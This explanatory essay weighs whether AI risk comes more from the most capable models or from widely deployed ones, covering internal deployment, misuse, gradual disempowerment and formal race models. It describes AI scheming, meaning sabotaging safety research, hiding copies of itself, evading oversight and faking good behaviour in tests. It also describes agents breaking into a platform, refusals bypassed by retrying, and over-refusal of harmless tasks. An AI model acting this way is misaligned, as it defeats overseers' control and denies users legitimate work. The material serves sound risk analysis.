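# Does the research frontier or the deployment frontier matter more for AI risk?

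## What the two frontiers are, and the gaps between them

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They train a model over months, use it for their own work, and then usually sell access to it. Other firms and states reproduce the capability some months later and spread cheaper versions through their economies. Some people who study catastrophic harm from AI think the danger comes mainly from whoever has the best model, while others think it comes from whoever puts AI into wide use, and from how fast they do it. People who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, have the same disagreement.

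The research frontier consists of the most capable models and methods that exist anywhere, released or not. The deployment frontier consists of the most capable systems in wide real use, and how quickly and widely people put them to use. A system that is available but not widely used is not part of the deployment frontier. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, points out that a model anyone may download can go unused because people lack the hardware or skill to run it, while a closed model with a simple chat window reaches a mass public. That public includes dangerous people, such as the ChatGPT user who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025.

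### Four kinds of deployment

"Deployment" can mean at least four things, and they differ in who gets the model and whether the developer can take it back.

| Kind of deployment | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, and AI systems that work for them | Yes |
| Partner access | Selected customers, testers or government bodies | Yes |
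| Public service | Anyone who accepts the terms, through an app or an API (an interface for other software) | Yes |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware to run a downloaded copy | No |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them has the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses a finer scale of six levels, which separates apps from APIs and downloadable models from fully open ones. For risk, the large step is to open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

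Outsiders know least about internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how an internal system may differ from the version customers get. It may have weaker safeguards. Companies experiment, for example, with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal system may also have permission to read, write and run code on the company's own machines, including the code that trains its successor. Much of this is inferred from incentives, since companies had published very little about their internal systems.

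Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed only if it is available exclusively within the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, model evaluation or the generation of training data, even if the public can use the same model. One of their examples is OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug a Codex training run. A model with access to training code does not lose that access when it is released, so the risks of internal use start before release and continue after it, and the narrower definition misses the later risks.

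### Three dates: R, P and F

For a given model, R is the day its developer first uses it internally, P is the day the public can first use it, and F is the day an open-weight model matches it. The internal-public gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. One measure of it is the time from R to P. Follower lag is the delay before a rival's model or an open-weight model reproduces a leading capability. Strictly, this lag starts at R, but outsiders seldom know that date, so the usual measure is the time from P to F.

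For Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the US company Anthropic, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts F at 4 November 2026, 64 days after P. On that date, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download with a matching score on a composite benchmark. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached such scores earlier with private models, which would make the gap from R to F longer by an unknown amount.

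Known values of R are scattered. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. P may never come, because a company can keep a system in-house for its whole lifetime, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

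The dates also don't have to fall in this order. If a developer withholds a model for long enough, F can come before P, so the public gets the capability without safeguards before it gets a version with them. If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, P and F are the same date. F also depends on the skill. An open-weight model may catch up on a general index but still trail in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

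**Between R and P**, the public cannot use the model, but the model can already cause harm. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the research group METR, which evaluates AI systems, warns that thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, and the model itself could pursue goals its developers did not intend. Safety testing before public release does little against theft, and it comes too late for the other two dangers if internal use has already begun.

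Theft of internal models also matters because they are the first to acquire capabilities useful for cyberattacks or bioweapon design, as Acharya and Delaney observe in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. A fast follower is a firm or state that quickly copies, adapts and deploys what others invent. Acharya and Delaney argue that it could reach the leading edge by theft only if it took a model fresh from training, because one stolen after release is already months old.

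Few people can prevent harm at this stage other than the developer's own security and monitoring staff and any government or partner that the developer informs. For example, in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and began to replace their own cryptography faster. They defend such testing because early discovery gives defenders time. It does, but for months only the companies and the officials they had told knew about the weaknesses. Other defenders could start work only when the government issued its public warning on 2 December.

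**Between P and F**, every customer can also use the model to do harm, and the earlier dangers remain. The developer still has a good deal of control because it can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. METR grants that testing before release can prevent many harms of this kind. But users can still sometimes extract harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

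Defenders in general can now use the model too, for example to find and repair flaws in their own software. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the lag of open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders. The preparation window is the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its availability without safeguards. It can open at R for the few defenders whom a developer informs, but for most it opens at P. If a user defeats the safeguards before F, defenders' window against that user closes then.

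**After F**, anyone with suitable hardware can run the capability privately, remove its safeguards and pass copies on. The safeguards may already be weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks, it occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. The original developer can do nothing about a copy on someone else's machine, so prevention falls to the police and those responsible for defending the targets, such as hospitals, banks and software maintainers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls such work "adaptation", meaning measures that reduce the damage without trying to change which capabilities exist or how they spread.

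### Four types of risk

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. For example, a coding model might plant hidden flaws in the software that monitors it, copy itself to outside servers and keep running there. Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain an advantage that rivals, courts and voters can no longer check. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that goes from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions by running its best model internally, and pulls ahead of everyone else without the public noticing.

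Misuse is deliberate harm by people with access to a system, as when a gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. Slow accumulated harm has no single culprit or date. For example, doctors, officials and loan officers might come to rely on AI advice until few of them can tell when it is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls over-reliance on AI that undermines human control "passive loss of control." Despite the name, it is closer to slow, accumulated harm, because it results from broad adoption and doesn't require any system to resist correction. When a system is widely used, even a tiny rate can amount to many people. The report cites platform data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, showed signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. It found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes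 any particular mental health issue, so the figure measures how many vulnerable people the system reaches rather than how many it harms.

### What "matters more" could mean

One frontier could matter more by being the better predictor of harm. Suppose an analyst forecasting next year's harm from AI could know only how capable the best model anywhere is, or only how capable the systems in wide use are and how widely people use them. Incident records and studies of how earlier technologies spread can help show which would be more useful, but both are biased. Harm among the public leaves victims, complaints and court cases, while an accident inside a laboratory may leave nothing outsiders can see, so a simple count of incidents will make the deployment frontier look like the better predictor. If measured lags show that systems in wide use match the best internal model within a few months, then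 the research frontier is mostly an early indicator of the deployment frontier, and it will be hard to tell from the data which predicts harm better.

A regulator instead needs to know at which frontier one intervention would prevent more harm, which may not be the frontier that better predicts harm. Misuse of an open-weight model happens after F, when nobody can alter or recall the copies, so any measure aimed at the model itself has to come earlier, though measures that protect the targets of misuse can still work later. Evidence on this meaning of "matters more" has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the intervention. Formal models of races can make that comparison in theory, and the record of safety testing under time pressure and the case of a withheld release offer rougher comparisons. A useful metric is marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report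 2026* defines as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The report warns that small additions can add up, so a series of releases may be dangerous even if each one looked harmless compared with the one before.

Governments also ask which frontier their own country should try to lead. The histories of semiconductors and drones are relevant because they show what advantage inventors gained over followers and when followers overtook them. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the US strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. That judgement is about national advantage, not risk. A country could be right to seek the lead on one frontier for economic or military reasons and still raise the risk for everyone, including its own citizens, by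 pushing its rivals to move faster.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the research frontier in late 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model in Raschka's comparison of 3 December, and Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models, including those behind the cryptography findings. The best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months behind the public leader. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, is about six months behind. It is less clear who leads in deployment. Gul counts dozens of developers with competitive models in China, which is more concerned with practical applications than with being first to artificial general intelligence. Some have gained users quickly. Within a year of its launch, MiMo, a model series from the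 electronics maker Xiaomi, accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That share is weak evidence about the far larger number of people who use AI through the companies' own apps.

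## Arguments that risk arises before release, and arguments that it arises with use

Carmakers crash-test a new model before they sell it, since hardly anyone is in danger from a car until people drive it. AI companies' safety policies have mostly followed the same pattern and centre on testing before public release. METR thinks that makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. People who worry about the research frontier deny that AI, like a car, poses little danger until it is used, while those who worry about the deployment frontier think this is broadly true, though some fear malicious customers and others mass adoption.

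### Danger from an unreleased model

METR argues that a powerful model can harm people who never use it, simply because a company possesses it or uses it internally, and that companies concentrate on safety work done shortly before public release. A company could therefore pass every release test and still expose the public to harm from model theft, insider misuse and rogue models. METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers and developers must take strong security measures long before anyone puts the results to use.

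Training is also hard to undo. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and can end the risks of internal use by telling its staff to stop using it. But the weights are still on its servers, where a thief can steal them.

One objection is that public release adds far more people who might do harm, and that testing before release can stop many of them. METR accepts this but replies that such testing isn't enough by itself, and that companies neglect other measures. It says they should test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, secure their weights before they train a stronger model, and tell the public more about what they have built. METR's claim that companies neglect these measures would hold even if most of the harm came after release. Autonomous action by a model was largely hypothetical when METR wrote in January 2025, but in July 2026 agents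 that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Models that build their successors

A more ambitious argument for the research frontier concerns automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design, build and train better ones. Stix and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loop in which a company uses its best model alongside its human researchers to produce a better model, which then takes over more of the research and helps produce an even better one. With each round, humans do less of the work and find the result harder to understand.

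Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed with a calculation about algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. They assume that efficiency normally improves threefold a year and that an internal model could raise this to ninefold. A ninefold improvement is two threefold improvements in succession, so the company would make a normal year's progress in six months. They call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but strictly it is a doubling, because growth compounds. A tripling would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, and a normal year's progress would take four months.

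The calculation also covers only one speed-up. Progress keeps accelerating only if the next model speeds up research again, and by enough to make up for the easy discoveries running out.

A fast loop would leave little time to check each model, since the company has a strong incentive to replace its AI researcher as soon as a better one is ready. It would also give a misaligned model an unusual opportunity to do harm. Stix and colleagues imagine a model assigned to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, and its developers give it more freedom. Training then rewards it for getting round ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal, because doing so helps it finish its work. Over many rounds, it learns to gather resources and avoid oversight. Researchers call it "scheming" when a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming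 model in this position could sabotage safety research, hide copies of itself and shape its successor.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, turns the loop into an argument about timing. It has two steps:

1. A company uses a model internally to automate AI research, and the model builds a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work on research, and the process starts again.

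The post argues that by the time a catastrophe happens in public deployment, it is too late to prevent, because the model that did the research has already fixed its successor's goals. The post's example comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In late 2027, a model called Agent-4 automates research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. Company and government leaders soon defer to Agent-5. If a descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, the time to intervene was more than two years earlier. The same reasoning applies to concentration of power, since a model loyal to a few people could build successors with the same loyalty.

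A company could withhold any model capable of taking over until it is safe. That would help somewhat, because a model needs more capability to take over from inside a company than it would if it were in wide public use. But AI Futures Notes expects the plan to fail. The model might fake good behaviour in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people who decide on its release. Companies and governments in a race would badly want to use it. It might also escape, or someone might steal its weights and release them. These objections concern models that are already superhuman in many fields, so they do not show that withholding a weaker model is pointless.

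A deeper objection is that the loop of self-improvement may never start. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the main bottlenecks to building powerful AI lie outside the technology, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their 2025 essay of the same name contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. AlphaZero could improve by playing millions of harmless games within hours, but self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, and that took over two decades.

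AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the need for huge amounts of data is a weakness of present methods, and AI systems doing research would look for better ones. The reply shows that the limit isn't fundamental, but not how soon AI will overcome it. The disagreement depends mainly on whether models will come to need much less real-world experience as they do more of the research.

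### Power that outsiders cannot see

Stix and colleagues argue that the loop could also give a few people great power, even if every model did as its developers intended. Outsiders can notice a company building data centres, but they might not notice if it made its models far better through software alone. Such a company could then do most of its work with AI systems, which lack the bargaining power of human staff. Coups have traditionally needed many accomplices, but an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next model might not need any others. They could gain capabilities that rival a state's before voters, courts or regulators knew.

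A constant delay between internal and public models may also matter more over time. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, uses forecasts of how much AI will speed up software research to compare people inside the leading company with outsiders whose models are three months older. In June 2028, insiders are forecast to work at 2.8 times the unaided speed and outsiders at about twice. In May 2029, the figures are 1,700 and 84, so the outsiders' disadvantage grows from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 20. These numbers are speculative, and according to the post they probably exaggerate the gap, because much of the outsiders' work isn't software research. The general point holds as long as progress is faster than exponential. If it were exponential, a fixed delay would always leave outsiders behind by the same factor.

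The best reason to doubt this scenario is that AI companies may need to release better models to keep their revenue growing. When a commenter raised this problem, the post's author replied that companies could sell existing models to more customers, show private demonstrations to investors, move into other businesses or get money from the government. Even so, the author put the chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale at only about 10%.

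The size of a company's lead may affect whether it releases its best model more than its need for revenue does. According to Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a company far ahead does best by selling its model at a high markup, while companies level with each other compete on the products they build with their models. A company with a narrow lead may do better to keep its best model and build products that rivals cannot match. If that is right, secrecy is more tempting when rivals are close behind, until they draw level. As of December 2026, the leading companies were still releasing new models while holding back stronger ones, which so far looks more like delay than permanent secrecy.

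### Risk at the pace of use

Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger comes later. They divide the path from a new idea to its effects into four stages, drawing on the theory of how innovations spread and on Jeffrey Ding, who uses the gap between innovation and diffusion to analyse competition between countries. Narayanan's conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give examples. Invention produces a capability, such as a large language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adoption begins when individuals make simple apps with it. Organisations, laws and habits change during adaptation, which is the slow stage. The last two stages make up diffusion.

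They argue that people experience the benefits and harms of AI when it is deployed, not when it is developed. Every stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of them because they come from regulation, liability, habit and the way organisations work. In their view, society therefore has time to respond and many points at which to do so. They conclude that policymakers should worry less about how fast capabilities improve and more about how people deploy them.

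Narayanan and Kapoor, like Solaiman, separate access from use, writing that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Their original essay cites a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

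The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals that spend years choosing a tool to predict sepsis, when the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. The two figures count different things, and neither measures how often a doctor changed a treatment because of a chatbot's answer.

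A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow adoption by hospitals need not slow the self-reinforcing loop. AI companies are skilled users of their own models, face little regulation and can start using a new model immediately. If the loop works, a company could have a vastly more capable model while most of the economy was still learning to use an old one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with their claim about outside bottlenecks, but they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that gradual effects do not by themselves show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

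The claim that risk arises with deployment is also ambiguous, because a company's internal use of a model is a form of deployment. If a model sabotages its developer's research, Narayanan and Kapoor could count that as confirmation, since the model was in use. But then their principle no longer favours paying more attention to public use than to what happens inside the company. It favours the deployment frontier only if internal use is a minor source of harm, which has to be shown separately.

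### Disempowerment without a rogue model

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could come from adoption alone. No model in their account has to disobey anyone. They make six claims, which reduce to this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems also depend on human work.
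2. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the systems depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.
3. The systems influence each other, so a loss of human influence over one weakens human influence over the rest.
4. People could end up unable to steer any of them, perhaps permanently and perhaps without enough resources to survive.

Competition drives the change. A company that keeps strict human oversight will lose to one that hands decisions to AI, and a country that restrains its companies may fall behind one that doesn't. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy. If wages disappear, most people lose their ability to influence what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in this situation to rentier states, which get their revenue from sources other than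 taxes and tend to respond less to their citizens.

Checks and balances might prevent this. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on it for income while it no longer depended on them for taxes. The podcast host Rob Wiblin put another version of the objection to David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, suggesting that if people own the AI systems, they will receive the profits and end up richer than ever. Duvenaud thought trying to set up such protections was a great idea. The paper argues that people can be rich and still lose their influence, even in a booming economy. It calls this "relative disempowerment".

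In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a better objection, which is that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, voters changing governments, and movements against technologies that people fear. A society that slid into disaster without serious opposition would be historically unusual. Kulveit and colleagues do explain that resistance might weaken because AI companies would use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, and governments could use AI to predict and stop protests. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be, so their outcome remains one possibility among several. Jedlička's alternative is also worrying because it includes major social conflict, some of which could start merely because people expect very powerful AI.

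*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses less concern, offering a guess that such scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It argues that people can deal with the problems as they emerge, and that handing decisions to an aligned AI might be good, given how selfish and incompetent humans can be. The guess isn't based on data. The argument that people can deal with problems as they emerge is stronger, but it depends on people still having enough influence to act when they notice them.

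The research frontier also matters in this argument, because people will not hand over most work and decisions until AI can do them well. But once publicly available models are good enough, a halt at the leading laboratory would do little to stop the handover.

### Misuse and the number of users

The risk of misuse grows with the number of users, because the more people have access to a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them will use it to do harm. If N people have access, and each independently has the same small chance p of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly Np when Np is small. If p is one in ten million, the chance of an attempt among a company's 5,000 employees is about 0.05% a year. Among 100 million users, the expected number of attempts is ten a year.

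The figures are invented, and real groups differ. Employees may have access to a model without safeguards, so one dishonest employee could do more damage than many customers. Customers who want to do harm must get past the safeguards, unless they can download the weights. The best model limits how severe an attack can be, and the breadth of access affects the number of attacks more than their severity.

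Wide access also helps defenders, and whether it helps them more than attackers depends on the field. AI Futures Notes argues that biology probably favours attackers more than hacking does. But a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. This is harder in hacking, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Overall, the post concludes that delaying release reduces misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over one to five years, and probably makes things worse in the long run.

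Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to protect the targets of attacks. They point out that the best defences against phishing are email filters, safer browsers and user training, and that nobody tries to stop criminals by limiting what people can write in an email. The AI Futures Project accepts that such measures work against ordinary criminals, but compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, against which a good password is no help. This reply is about loss of control, so it does little to weaken the case for protecting targets against human attackers.

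A company could also keep its public models well behind its internal ones and give the better models only to defenders. According to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology partners in April 2026 so that defenders could get ahead before others acquired similar capabilities. AI Futures Notes warns that withholding better models from the public permanently would take discipline and cost a lot of revenue. If a large jump in capability then reached the public anyway, society would be less prepared for it. Misuse may also be the wrong focus. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should treat Mythos as a case about loss of control, a danger that giving the model to fewer customers does not remove.

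### Who should have access

In June, Howard (2026), an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a rule for anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement. Under this rule, the company with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. Howard argues that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that no company would gain a dangerous advantage. Howard accuses Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for such research while hindering others who try to do the same. Howard would rather open self-improvement up to as many people as possible than slow it.

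The rule would not by definition stop the frontier, because other companies could still advance it. Suppose company A leads. The rule bars A's researchers from using its best model, but company B's researchers can use it to build a better one. B must then stop using its new model for research, while A and everyone else can use it to overtake B. The rule would keep any one company from running the self-reinforcing loop alone on its own best model, which is valuable if the main worry is concentration of power. It might do little to prevent loss of control, since several companies would be running the loop between them. It would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily see what a company does with its own model.

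AI Futures Notes comes close to Howard's position. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it favors public release before the company uses them for its own research. Access for everyone would spread power more evenly, let outside researchers study the models and use them for safety work, and show the public what is coming.

OpenAI has long made a similar case for what it calls iterative deployment. It argues that people and institutions adapt best to systems they can try, that several small improvements are easier to absorb than one large one, and that real use exposes faults that tests miss. On this view, a developer should release each generation as it comes rather than wait for something far more powerful.

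AI Futures Notes says faster AI research is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing a model. Rivals can use the model to automate their own research or train their models on its outputs (distillation). That brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leader's lead, which leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. The post says the benefits probably outweigh this harm, and suggests that companies could block the use of their models for frontier research. But such blocks also hinder people whom wide access was meant to help. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, several safety researchers complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable interfered with their work, and one reported refusals on tasks as harmless as reviewing documents.

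Frequent releases may also give people too little time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that earlier technologies arrived gradually. Someone who bought a computer and a dial-up connection in the 1990s had often practised at work or at a friend's house first. New AI capabilities reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and users must keep deciding whether to adopt them. The benefit OpenAI claims therefore depends on how much changes with each release and how much time passes between releases. It also depends on the gap between internal and public models staying small, because if internal progress accelerates while the release schedule stays the same, each release will be a bigger jump than the last.

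Some of the benefits don't require public release. *Model access for third-parties* proposes giving outside safety groups access to the best internal models, because it expects public models to trail them by three to six months. AI Futures Notes objects that limited access would miss most of the benefits, because only full release shows what a model can really do and makes society at large aware of it. METR suggests that disclosure alone can help, since people who know that a company can generate convincing fake photographs can be suspicious of photographs even if they can't use the generator.

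The two sides partly agree. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors all accept that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. They disagree about whether such progress is likely. AI Futures Notes concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. According to Jack Clark, about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 for help with pacing AI progress.

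The table sets out what each position leads one to expect, with a dash where its supporters make no clear prediction.

| Position | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Misuse | Slow accumulated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger before release (METR) | Models cause harm during training or internal use | Companies gain great power before the public knows | Thieves and staff do harm that release tests cannot prevent | – |
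| Self-reinforcing loop (Stix and colleagues, AI Futures Notes) | Risk rises as AI does more of the research, and tests before release come too late | A small group pulls ahead unseen, and a fixed lag costs outsiders more each year | Delaying release helps at first and may hurt later | – |
| Normal technology (AI as Normal Technology) | Monitoring and other ordinary controls are enough | – | Protecting targets works better than restricting models | Harm appears in unforeseen forms as use spreads |
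| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | People lose influence even if every model obeys | States and companies need people less and serve them less | – | Harm grows as AI takes over more work and decisions |
| More users, more misuse | – | – | Attacks increase with the number of people who hold a capability | – |
| Access for everyone but the leader (Howard) | The frontier stops advancing | Rivals stay close together | – | – |
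| Iterative deployment (OpenAI) | Real use reveals faults while models are still weak | – | Defenders learn early, at the price of some early misuse | Small steps give people time to adapt |

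## What formal models of technology races predict

AI Futures Notes warned that distillation would shrink the leader's lead. The warning assumes that a developer far ahead of its rivals has more time to make its systems safe. Economists and political scientists have examined this assumption using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In several of their models, a big enough lead protects everyone, but only if the followers behave in certain ways both while they are behind and after they have lost.

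### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
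4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability counts compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so when µ is 10 the more capable team usually wins however careful it is, while when µ is 0.1 almost any team can win by dropping them.

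Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4, and B can beat it with any safety level below 0.3. Winning at just under 0.3 is worth about 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.25, because A avoids disaster half the time and B then gets 0.5. B would therefore cut its precautions to win, so A has to lower its own safety level to 0.4. B would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more than the 0.2 it expects from losing, so A wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

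More generally, if A leads by Δ and chooses safety s, B gets just under s − Δ by undercutting A and (1 − e)s by losing. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety A can choose without giving B a reason to undercut it, up to the maximum of 1.

| A's lead (Δ) | A's safety when e = 0.5 | A's safety when e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
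| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

This model gives the purest version of the claim that a lead makes AI safer. Teams that are level take no precautions, and a team that is ahead puts its whole lead into safety until its system is completely safe. The model does not include time, so treating a lead as extra time for safety work is an interpretation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include time. It assumes that the chance of an aligned AI rises with the months of safety research before deployment, with diminishing returns, so an extra month helps a leader that has done little of this research more than one that has done a lot.

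Armstrong and colleagues also work out the danger when teams know less about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If two teams know nothing about either's capability, each has an even chance of winning without dropping its precautions, so recklessness would endanger a prize it may win anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose. When both teams know both capabilities and are nearly level, the leader has to drop its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, but their formulas allow exceptions. For example, with two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster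 is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that competition adds to the danger, but for a different reason. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources that they can spend on speed or safety, and more of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

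### Luck and desperate followers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on the race's "decisiveness", m. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 73% chance of winning when m is 5 and an 88% chance when m is 10, and its chance approaches certainty as m grows. In less decisive races, luck matters more and a state gains less by cutting corners, so these races are generally safer.

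Luck also changes the result about information. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of its production, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. The case fits the model, but it is a weak test because they chose it as an illustration.

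In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) separate knowing how to build a technology from using it. Two states gain knowledge at random over time, and a state that reaches the top level of knowledge can use the technology without risk. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. The leader can therefore be ahead on the research frontier without deploying anything.

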